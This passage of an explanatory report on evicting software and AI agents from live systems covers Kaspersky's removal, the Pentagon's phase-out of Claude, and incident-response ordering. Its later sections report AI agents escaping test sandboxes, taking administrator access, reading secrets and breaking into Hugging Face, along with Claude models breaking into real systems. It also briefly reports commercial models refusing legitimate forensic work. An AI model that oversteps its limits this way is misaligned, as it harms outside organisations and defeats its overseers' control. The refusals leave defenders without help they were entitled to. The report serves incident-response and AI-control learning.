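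Alegeus and DigiCert settled their dispute, and all the certificates were revoked after five days. This was well past the deadline, but the deadline still helped get them revoked. DigiCert could probably have revoked many of them sooner if it had decided beforehand which services counted as critical.

### The removal of Kaspersky software

Governments have also removed software that was working as intended. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer, and the department feared that the Russian government could exploit that access. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy.

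A 2017 order gave federal agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky's products, 60 to plan their removal and 90 to begin removing them. That November, an official told Congress that about 15% of agencies had found any. Congress then passed a wider ban, which took effect on 1 October 2018, more than a year after the order. An appeals court rejected the company's challenges in November 2018. The products were hard to remove partly because other manufacturers had built Kaspersky's technology into products sold under their own names.

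The duration is clearer than the cost, because the order and the law set deadlines but no budget, and there seems to be no public total of what agencies spent.

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions on Kaspersky to private customers, with software updates to end on 29 September. In September, many American users found that Kaspersky had replaced its program with another company's antivirus. The swap was quick because it was automatic, but some users complained that they hadn't expected it.

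### The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department set out to remove Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, from its systems because of a dispute over contract terms. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

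Fortune (2026) quotes the Pentagon's objection to a supplier inserting itself into the chain of command by restricting a critical capability. It also quotes the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and not operational decisions.

On 27 February, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

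The first deadline was 27 August, six months after the announcement. The March order moved it to 2 September. A second, almost identical memo, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense, restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, and that order was less than a page long. In July its research laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

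People close to the work expected replacing Anthropic's models to be difficult. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Two days later, Reuters reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its military intelligence and targeting platform, because it had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of the platform's prompts and workflows. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

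Some of the lock-in Reuters found came from people's preferences. Staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and developers didn't want to lose agents they had built. Some were deliberately slow to replace Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement before the deadline. That was a reasonable gamble if a settlement would have made the work unnecessary.

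By September, officials described a much smoother change. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said some Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. He also said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on one model. On 11 October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

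Both men had an interest in a smooth transition, because Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir's customers value being able to switch models. Neither gave figures for work lost during it. The users who complained in March also had a stake, since they liked the tool they were losing.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled in one of Anthropic's two cases that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a different law. The majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that keeping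 Claude in its systems posed a national security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. By then the work of removing Claude was largely over, so a win for Anthropic wouldn't by itself put Claude back.

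### Are AI models easier to swap than older software?

Lock-in arguably matters less for AI models than for older software, because most models take instructions in ordinary language and return text, and many suppliers offer similar interfaces. A program that sends requests to one model can often send them to another after a small change. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

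The Pentagon's experience partly supports this. If Michael's figures are right, most of the work moved in about six months, much less time than Saunders estimated for certification alone. Sankar says people building applications on the platform now choose their own models, which should make the next change easier.

But six months is a long time for something that in theory takes minutes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent, with no direct connection to weapons. Staff still had to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement needed security approval. She also worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. An agent that makes payments or changes records would probably be harder to replace, because its mistakes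 take effect before anyone reviews them.

Website certificates should be easier to replace than AI models because they are far more standardised. A new certificate does exactly the same job as the old one, and DigiCert's customers didn't need to change supplier to get one. Most still couldn't install replacements in a day, because they installed certificates by hand or didn't know they had to replace them.

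An engineer at the shop could probably connect the refund agent to a different model in an afternoon. The new model would have the same payment key, database permissions and refund queue, and it would read the same complaints. The swap might stop the wrong refunds if the old model's judgement caused them, though staff would need to check the new model's decisions for a while. It would not fix a stolen key or a faulty rule in the surrounding code.

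## In what order do responders remove it?

Once the shop decides to remove the refund agent, its engineers have to choose where to start, and a poor choice can undo later steps. Most published advice on the order comes from government agencies and is about break-ins by people, so some of it needs adapting for an agent.

### From general principles to a ready-made plan

The most general of the current documents is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, which Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It replaced a handbook from 2012, when organisations usually recovered from an incident within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition concentrates on decisions, such as how urgent an incident is, when to begin recovery and what must be true before anyone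 declares it over. It omits step-by-step instructions because methods change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for one document to cover. It helps a shop write a plan in advance, but is less useful to an engineer watching an agent issue refunds.

CISA's advice after the SolarWinds compromise is much more specific. Intruders had added malicious code to several versions of Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product, and in some organisations they went on to take over the systems that check logins. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) gave federal agencies a list of steps to follow in exact order before, during and after the eviction. Agencies that found further signs of the intruder had to finish by 16 July 2021 or within 90 days of the discovery.

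The work required each agency to disconnect its network from the internet for three to five days. CISA had warned agency leaders in March, in *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), that eviction would be costly and that an incomplete eviction could leave the intruder undetected for a long time. Even a complete eviction was not guaranteed to remove the intruder; Goldstein, a senior CISA official, wrote in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* that the steps would reduce the likelihood of a remaining foothold.

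That list suited one campaign, but in July 2025 CISA released free software that drafts a plan for other incidents, according to CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released*. The responder describes what the intruder did, in ordinary words or with entries from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A playbook builder then matches the description to COUN7ER, a database of more than 100 actions for containing and evicting intruders. Responders can also load an existing plan or start from a template for a common attack such as ransomware, according to CISA's *Rapid Remediation Playbooks at Your Fingertips*. Jermaine Roebuck of CISA said that organisations had struggled for years to choose the right steps and put them in the right order.

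The tool starts from an intruder's methods, so it would probably help least with an agent that did all its damage through permissions it was meant to have.

### Contain it at once, or watch first?

Responders disagree about whether to act as soon as they find an intruder. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), by CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes the case for waiting and lists several hasty actions as common mistakes. Changing an affected machine before copying its memory can destroy evidence. Resetting one password early may achieve little, because the intruder probably has others or can create more. Blocking the intruder's network address does little to stop them, since they can switch to another, and responders can no longer see what the intruder is doing. An intruder who realises they have been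 noticed may also hide their tracks or do more damage, for example by setting off ransomware.

This argument holds only if the opponent will notice and react, has footholds the responders haven't found, and does harm slowly enough to tolerate in the meantime. Nelson and colleagues warn that deliberate delay can be dangerous because the intruder may gain more access or reach other systems.

In 2014, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, monitored an intruder before removing them. It learned in March that the intruder was taking data, and watched them for about two months with help from the FBI and the National Security Agency. It decided to remove the intruder after seeing them install software that recorded keystrokes on database administrators' computers, according to Krebs on Security (2016). Staff did this over a long weekend in late May,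 in an operation they named the "Big Bang". They reset administrators' accounts, created new accounts for users whose old ones the intruder had compromised, and took affected systems offline.

According to SecurityWeek, a second intruder had entered on 7 May with credentials stolen from a contractor. That intruder remained after the eviction, although OPM was confident that the plan had worked. OPM didn't discover the second intruder until April 2015. By then the intruder had taken security clearance files and fingerprints. The breach exposed personal information about more than 21 million people.

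CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack* quotes Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of security operations, on the timing of the eviction: "The risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone". By then, the greater risk was leaving the intruder in too long. His reasoning was sound for the intruder he knew about. An earlier eviction would have ended before the second intruder arrived, so it might not have kept that intruder out either. The case shows that two months of close observation can miss a second intruder on the same network, and that a simultaneous eviction removes only the footholds responders have identified.

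The account comes from *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a staff report from the House Oversight Committee. OPM disagreed with much of it, and the committee's senior Democrat declined to support it, partly because he thought it neglected the role of contractors.

Australia has since softened its support for evicting intruders everywhere at once. The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) *Guidelines for Cyber Security Incidents* (2024) recommended doing all the work in a single planned outage where possible, so that intruders had no time to set up other ways in. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) replaced this with advice to coordinate and sequence the work while weighing business needs. ASD's *Information security manual (December 2026)* (2026) still lets an organisation leave an intruder in place to learn more, but only briefly and "in limited circumstances",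 after consulting lawyers and the system's owners. For malicious code, it recommends isolating infected machines as a priority.

Watching an automated process before revoking its access is harder to justify when the process acts quickly. OPM's intruder took months to approach the most sensitive records, while Knight Capital's router lost about $10 million a minute. If the refund agent approves one wrong refund a minute, the shop will pay 60 of them during an hour of observation.

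The case is even weaker if the process isn't an adversary. A program with a bug won't conceal its activity because an engineer has opened its logs, so engineers don't need to work in secret. They still need to preserve evidence, but they can copy the logs while payments are on hold.

When responders suspect an intruder but don't want to alert them, the five agencies suggest quietly reducing the affected account's privileges. The shop could hold the payment queue and let the agent keep reading complaints, which might look like an ordinary delay to an outsider. This would stop the queued payments while engineers looked for other footholds, but it wouldn't stop someone using a copied payment key. Holding the queue makes sense whatever the cause, so the shop can do it before diagnosing the problem.

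Responders can automate some of this. Nelson and colleagues suggest configuring security tools to take certain containment actions automatically, and authorising suppliers in advance to do the same. For agent incidents, OpenAI would automate only narrow containment actions that the organisation has already approved, and leave serious or ambiguous cases to people. An automatic hold on refunds fits that limit well because staff can easily reverse it, but automatic deletion of the agent's account does not.

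### The sequence and the reasons for it

No single list suits every system, but the combined published advice gives a fairly consistent order. This order applies after responders have taken any emergency measures needed to stop rapid losses.

1. **Establish the scope.** Responders trace each credential that the process could have used to the systems it opens. CISA told agencies that if they couldn't confirm that all the activity was harmless, they should assume the intruder had the most powerful administrator credentials on the affected server. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely somewhere else.

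2. **Preserve evidence.** Later steps restart and erase machines, so responders copy memory and logs first. CISA also told agencies to discuss their plans only on systems that the intruder couldn't read.

3. **Cut outward network access.** An intruder who is still connected can answer each change the responders make, perhaps by adding an account as they disable another. Disconnection also stops further theft. CISA allowed an exception for agencies that could identify every compromised machine and account with confidence. They could disconnect only those.

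4. **Halt new work.** SolarWinds agencies were dealing with people, but an agent also has queues and schedules. If responders revoke its access while jobs are still starting, some jobs may fail halfway and leave, for example, a refund that the shop has recorded but not paid.

5. **Revoke grants, then tokens.** The grant goes first because it can replace a cancelled token. OpenAI likewise recommends that a suspension stop new credentials from being issued, end the affected tasks and sessions, and pass the revocation on to other systems. CISA applied the same logic to Microsoft's cloud, where agencies had to secure their administrator accounts before revoking all existing tokens.

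6. **Replace any issuing key that the process could have copied.** On many company networks, Windows uses one special account's password to protect the tickets that prove who has logged in. Someone who knows that password can forge tickets. Windows remembers two passwords for the account, so agencies had to reset it twice and let the first reset reach every server before starting the second.

7. **Rebuild altered systems.** CISA told agencies to rebuild any machine that the intruder had changed, but said they might not need to rebuild one where the intruder had only read data. Agencies changed the rest of their passwords after this step. A new password entered on an infected machine could go straight to the intruder.

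8. **Restore in stages.** Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, fixing the original cause, and bringing essential services back in the right order.

9. **Watch for a return.** Renewed activity may be the only sign that the scope was wrong, in which case responders have to go back to the beginning for the systems they missed.

Some of these steps can overlap or happen in a different order. CISA placed the first password reset immediately after disconnection, well before the general round of password changes, because the reset could take a long time to spread across a large network. Staff could remove known malware while they waited. An organization whose agent never had access to an issuing key can skip that step.

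### What to add for an AI agent

Responders can stop an AI agent, rebuild it and give it new credentials, and it may still repeat its mistakes because it has loaded the same saved information. OpenAI lists corrupted memory among the failures to test for, since a harmful influence can carry over to later tasks and other users. It also recommends tracking who owns and reviews an agent's skills (packages of instructions it loads for particular kinds of work) and connectors (links to other services). A connector that was read-only when the organisation approved it may gain the ability to make changes after an update.

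| Item | What can happen if it stays | What the responder does |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | The agent applies a false rule or planted instruction to new tasks | Save a copy as evidence, then clear it or restore only entries that someone has checked |
| Instruction files and skills | A replacement agent loads the same faulty instructions | Compare them with the last reviewed version |
| Schedules | A timer starts the agent again | Disable each entry, including entries in other companies' systems |
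| Connectors | A link to another service keeps its own grant | Check its current permissions and revoke the grant at that service |
| Sub-agents and delegated tasks | They continue with access that the agent passed on | Stop each one, revoke its access and check its recent work |

Finding these items takes time if nobody has recorded them. Among its September changes, ASD recommended a register of AI agents that lists each one's owner, purpose, identities, accounts and credentials, and the tools, permissions and data stores it can use. The register would show a responder most of the connectors and perhaps the stored memory. ASD doesn't specifically call for it to list schedules or queued work, so a responder with a complete register would still have to look for the refund agent's nightly job. ASD also recommended central logs of every tool call, which could reveal jobs the agent created for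 itself.

### Removing the refund agent

At 14:00 the shop notices the wrong refunds but doesn't yet know the cause. It can work through the sequence as follows.

| Time | What staff do | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Hold the payment queue | The 40 refunds stay unpaid, and nothing is lost if the alarm proves false |
| 14:05 | List the agent's access and copy its logs, memory and instruction files | Ending the program may erase what is in its working memory |
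| 14:15 | Block the agent's network access, disable the nightly job, and stop the agent and both sub-agents | Nothing can start new work while staff remove permissions |
| 14:25 | Revoke the database grant and then the token; end the cloud session | The agent can't renew the token |
| 14:40 to 10:00 the next day | Give invoicing, fraud checks and the monthly accounts their own payment keys | The old key keeps those services running during the change |
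| 10:00 | Cancel the old key and confirm that the payment provider refuses it | Nothing the shop wants to keep still needs it |
| Afterwards | Check the refunds and release the valid ones in small batches | A sudden release could overload the payment provider |

A hurried engineer is most likely to make a mistake with the payment key. If someone cancels it at 14:05, the payment provider immediately starts refusing the other three services that use it too. Invoices stop, and orders either pile up or go out unchecked, depending on how the shop set up its fraud checks. The staff investigating the faulty agent now have three more failures to deal with, and customers are complaining.

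Two obvious repairs could restore the agent's access. Reinstating the old key, if the provider allows it, would let the agent back in along with the services. Putting the new key in the shared settings file that all the services read would also give it to the agent if the agent reads that file.

The shop avoids both problems by issuing a separate key to each service while the old one still works. It moves one service at a time, checking that each can reach the payment provider. The provider's log may show what is still using the old key, but the monthly accounts program might use it only at the end of the month, so a night with no recorded use is weak evidence that the program doesn't need it. An engineer should run that program by hand before cancelling the old key.

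This order leaves the old key valid for 20 hours, which is too long if someone outside the shop may have copied it. In that case, the shop should ask whether the payment provider can block refunds made with the key and leave its other functions working. If the provider can't, the shop may have to cancel the key at once and accept the outage.

### Deciding that the eviction is complete

ASD used to recommend capturing and analysing all network traffic for at least seven days after an eviction. It now recommends closer monitoring until the organisation has enough evidence that the intruders are gone and haven't returned. Its December manual lists what to consider:

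- whether investigators know how the intruders got in and how far they went
- whether responders have found and dealt with the footholds and other unauthorised routes
- whether they have rebuilt the affected system, restored it from a good backup or otherwise verified it
- whether they have dealt with the compromised accounts, credentials, keys and trust relationships
- whether a search for continuing or renewed activity has found nothing

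Only the last of these relies on a lack of alerts. Nobody can prove that a search for footholds was complete, so the decision to reconnect also involves judgement. CISA told agencies to verify each step, report the remaining risk to senior leaders, and let those leaders decide when to reconnect. It advised them to stay alert for weeks afterwards because this intruder had shown extreme patience. It also warned that someone using stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user, which is a good reason not to put much trust in a lack of alerts.

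A simple calculation shows how much a quiet period is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a foothold remains after the clean-up, and *d* the chance that monitoring would detect it during the period if it did. If there are no alerts, the chance that a foothold remains becomes

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose the shop starts with a 20% chance that it missed something. If its monitoring would catch 30% of such cases in a week, a quiet week lowers that chance to about 15%. If its monitoring would catch 95%, a quiet week lowers it to about 1%. Responders rarely know the starting chance or the catch rate, *d*, but they can improve their estimate of *d* by staging a harmless version of the activity they are looking for and checking whether an alert appears.

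The shop can also test some things directly by trying the old key, confirming that the database refuses the agent, and checking the next morning that the nightly job didn't run. It should then keep watching for at least one full cycle of the agent's least frequent job. A seven-day watch that began on the 10th would miss a job set for the 30th.

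## What happened when AI agents had to be removed from live systems?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face both had to carry out much of this sequence against the same AI agents. OpenAI was testing the agents and found that they had broken out of their test environment. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, found them in the production systems that its users depend on.

The fullest source is OpenAI's technical report on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside study based on a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, but it covers only 26 June to 13 July. The main clean-up began on 19 July, so the account of it is OpenAI's own, although the company hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings.

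### The first clean-up

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. It turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many agents looked for ready-made answers instead of solving their tasks. They installed software from an internal package server, and many test runs shared a credential for that server.

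On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the package server and added accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were misusing the server, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Staff restoring it the next day found added software, altered settings and an unauthorised account. This time they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had stopped giving new test runs the shared credential and had blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It also reported a flaw to JFrog, which develops the server software.

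OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents had outside access again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

The responders had followed several published recommendations, such as preserving evidence before rebuilding. But they had treated the incident mainly as a compromised server, and the agents' reasons for misusing the server hadn't changed. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves. The research model responsible for most of the activity had also been trained to be more persistent.

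### The second removal

Agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't know this when its monitoring tool raised another alert, about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. That day, agents used material left behind by earlier activity to regain administrator access.

| Time (UTC) | What OpenAI's responders did |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 17:37 | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
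| 20 July, first hours | Ended six pods (groups of programs that run together) created by agents, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories, which are storage areas on the package server |
| Later on 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from starting and cut off most outward network access |
| By 23 July | Reported that all workloads using the research model's family had shut down, and locked away the models |
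| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and stopped another checkpoint from the same family |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Each checkpoint can run as a separate model, so a company that stops the latest version may still have earlier ones running.

Stopping the test runs didn't remove what the agents had created. One agent added an administrator account at 16:48 on 19 July. Responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

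OpenAI stopped the runs before it cut most of the network access, whereas CISA told the SolarWinds victims to disconnect first. OpenAI's approach was probably sensible because it was running the agents itself, while the SolarWinds victims couldn't switch off the intruders and had to disconnect them. Network restrictions were still worth adding because nobody could be sure that every run had stopped.

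OpenAI also erased and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster those machines belonged to, including its database and storage. The agents had had the highest level of control over the cluster, so removing the known footholds wasn't enough. OpenAI eventually removed the package server from that research environment.

Resuming work took much longer than pausing it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, safer way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. A significant number were still on hold on 18 August, a month after the alert.

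### What Hugging Face did

Hugging Face had a more familiar problem because its staff saw the agents as intruders. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed the footholds they found and rebuilt the compromised machines. They revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then started replacing others as a precaution, much as Cloudflare had done in 2023. They also tightened the rules on what could run in the company's clusters.

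Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. It still advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

To work out what the agents had touched, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to sort through a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. It first tried leading commercial models hosted by their providers, but they refused. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker.

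The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The company finished an analysis in hours and said this would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the log, and the credentials mentioned in it, from going to another company.

Hugging Face told the commercial model providers about its experience but didn't conclude that they should drop their filters. It advised defenders to choose and approve a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. That is reasonable for a company with suitable computers and staff. A small company could more easily ask its AI provider in advance how it handles forensic work, or hire an incident response firm that already has a model available.

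### Recognising the problem

Around 26 May, a month before the first alert to OpenAI's security staff, an internal team saw an agent with internet access it was not supposed to have. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't understand that agents were exchanging information, or why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

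A hacking alert is also easy to explain away when its suspected source is a hacking test. Staff correctly traced the June alert to ExploitGym, which may have made it seem less urgent. The shop could make the same mistake if the refund agent's payments jumped just after a holiday, when staff expect more returns.

Agents regained outside access on 8 July, and the next alert that led OpenAI to intervene came eleven and a half days later. OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. The company believes the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is harder to show that a monitor will catch a new incident than one investigators have already studied.

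Weekend timing may have played some part. The three alerts at OpenAI in June and July all came on weekends, and the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on a Saturday. Neither company blames weekend staffing, but Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Deciding to stop

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue probably did the most harm. The responders knew which test was responsible and could have stopped it, but it ran for another week, until the agents themselves put the server out of action. OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons. Stopping the test would have meant losing some research time, which is minor compared with the outages that made DigiCert's customers ask for more time.

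On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that time the responders spent investigating and how much they spent deciding what to do, so they may have acted as soon as they understood what they were seeing. Meanwhile, from 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials, including some belonging to the security monitoring tool. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved the task it had been given. Pausing the runs during the investigation could have left the responders with fewer secrets to replace.

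### Finding every instance

Knight Capital had eight servers to check, whereas about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, each in a separate sandbox, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside researchers' findings. Even if a responder had ended 1,000 of them, about 200 would have remained.

OpenAI had to search in several ways. Searching for the test name, ExploitGym, would miss the research model's other work, and shutting down everything that used the model would miss related checkpoints that ran separately. Staff found one such checkpoint on 29 July, after OpenAI had received a report that all the model family's workloads were shut down and had stopped the research model and its derivatives. The checkpoint had little traffic, which probably helped it escape notice. OpenAI doesn't suggest that it did anything wrong in the ten days after responders started stopping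 the tests.

The shop would need to search by more than the refund agent's name, because a developer may have copied the agent for testing or used the same instructions and permissions in an agent with a different name. The shop would find some of these copies by looking for every program that uses the agent's credentials and every place its instructions are stored.

### Coordinating between organisations

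Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, but the agents kept running at OpenAI for another six days. Hugging Face could remove them from its own systems, but it couldn't shut them down because it didn't know where they were running. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it said it didn't know which model was responsible.

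OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was affected. At that point neither company had connected the intrusion with OpenAI's tests. The news site The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

Credentials linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found credentials for Hugging Face in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Willison, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave, recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company asked Hugging Face to help revoke them and learned that they no longer worked. Hugging Face had rotated two of them while responding to the intrusion it had announced. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's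 package server in its own investigation.

The responders had preserved the files in the storage account before removing them. If they had simply deleted everything the agents had put there, they might have lost the evidence linking the two incidents. Hugging Face's early announcement also helped by giving OpenAI an incident to compare with its own.

The agents also reached other companies' services. The Decoder cites an OpenAI update that mentions compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. In each case, OpenAI could stop its agents, but only the account's owner or the platform could revoke the credential. The same problem had slowed some of Drift's customers in 2025.

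Outsiders had little information at first. At the end of July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's much shorter one. OpenAI published its full technical report later. Until then, a company searching its own logs for the agents would have had to rely mostly on the account from Hugging Face, the victim.

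### OpenAI's new stopping rules

In August, OpenAI set a time limit for deciding whether to pause an agent's activity. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If an agent appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

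Under the new rule, staff must pause an agent if a highest-priority alert is genuine or if nobody can explain it in time. In June, the on-call staff let the test run although they knew the alert was genuine. Had the rule applied on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents started reading secrets. But the rule covers alerts from the newer monitoring system, and the 19 July alert came from a conventional security tool, so a repeat of the same events might not trigger it.

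OpenAI is also writing down who may make the main decisions in such an incident, including whether to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders and approve a restart. It is defining which behaviour staff must escalate, and is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people paged don't respond.

OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The company had also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it improved its defences. Fortune reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had another reason for them, having judged that an unreleased model called Astra posed a critical cybersecurity risk.

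The rule allowing 30 minutes for a decision didn't guarantee a quick stop. On 20 September, a research model reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). Part of that time may have passed before anyone received an alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. A prompt decision therefore might not have been enough. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

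In November, OpenAI described a replacement called Control Room, a central system that tracks every job in which a research model is producing output (OpenAI, *Control Room*). Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, Control Room halts the model's output within 35 seconds. Under the wider policy in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

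| Source of delay | July 2026 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing renewed outside access | 11.5 days until the next alert | An alert within 30 minutes of the monitor picking up the activity, as a target |
| Deciding to stop | 5 hours 34 minutes, including investigation | 30 minutes for the most serious alerts |
| Halting a job's output | No time given | 35 seconds from the decision |
| Finding every instance | Ten days to the last known checkpoint | A central record of research jobs; no time given |
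| Connecting the two firms' investigations | Seven days after Hugging Face cut off access | Named people to decide on notifying outsiders; no time given |

The 35-second limit is a large improvement on a switch that failed, but by itself it would have saved little time in July, because most of the delay came from noticing the agents and deciding what to do. The central record may be more useful than the speed, since it should help responders find a quiet checkpoint like the one that ran until 29 July.

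If Control Room itself breaks down, it also stops models from producing output. After their outages, Google and Cloudflare chose instead to let traffic through when a check fails. OpenAI's choice suits research, where a false stop mainly wastes time, but it would be harder to accept for an agent that answers customers all day.

Even an instant halt would have left the 22 administrator accounts and the files in the outside storage account for responders to deal with.

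### Anthropic's disclosures

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's assessment, published in September, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

According to Security Arsenal (2026), the last of the four disclosures concerned a break-in in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The public learned of it about eight months later. Anthropic may have known sooner, so the break-in went unnoticed for at most about eight months. At OpenAI, 12 days passed between the agents regaining outside access and the company realising that they had probably broken into Hugging Face.

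OpenAI's quick discovery was partly luck, because the agents also set off an alert in the company's own systems and their main victim had already noticed them. Security Arsenal, which sells security services, writes that the organisations in the January case did not know a machine was targeting them. Nobody starts removing an agent unless the tester or the victim notices it.

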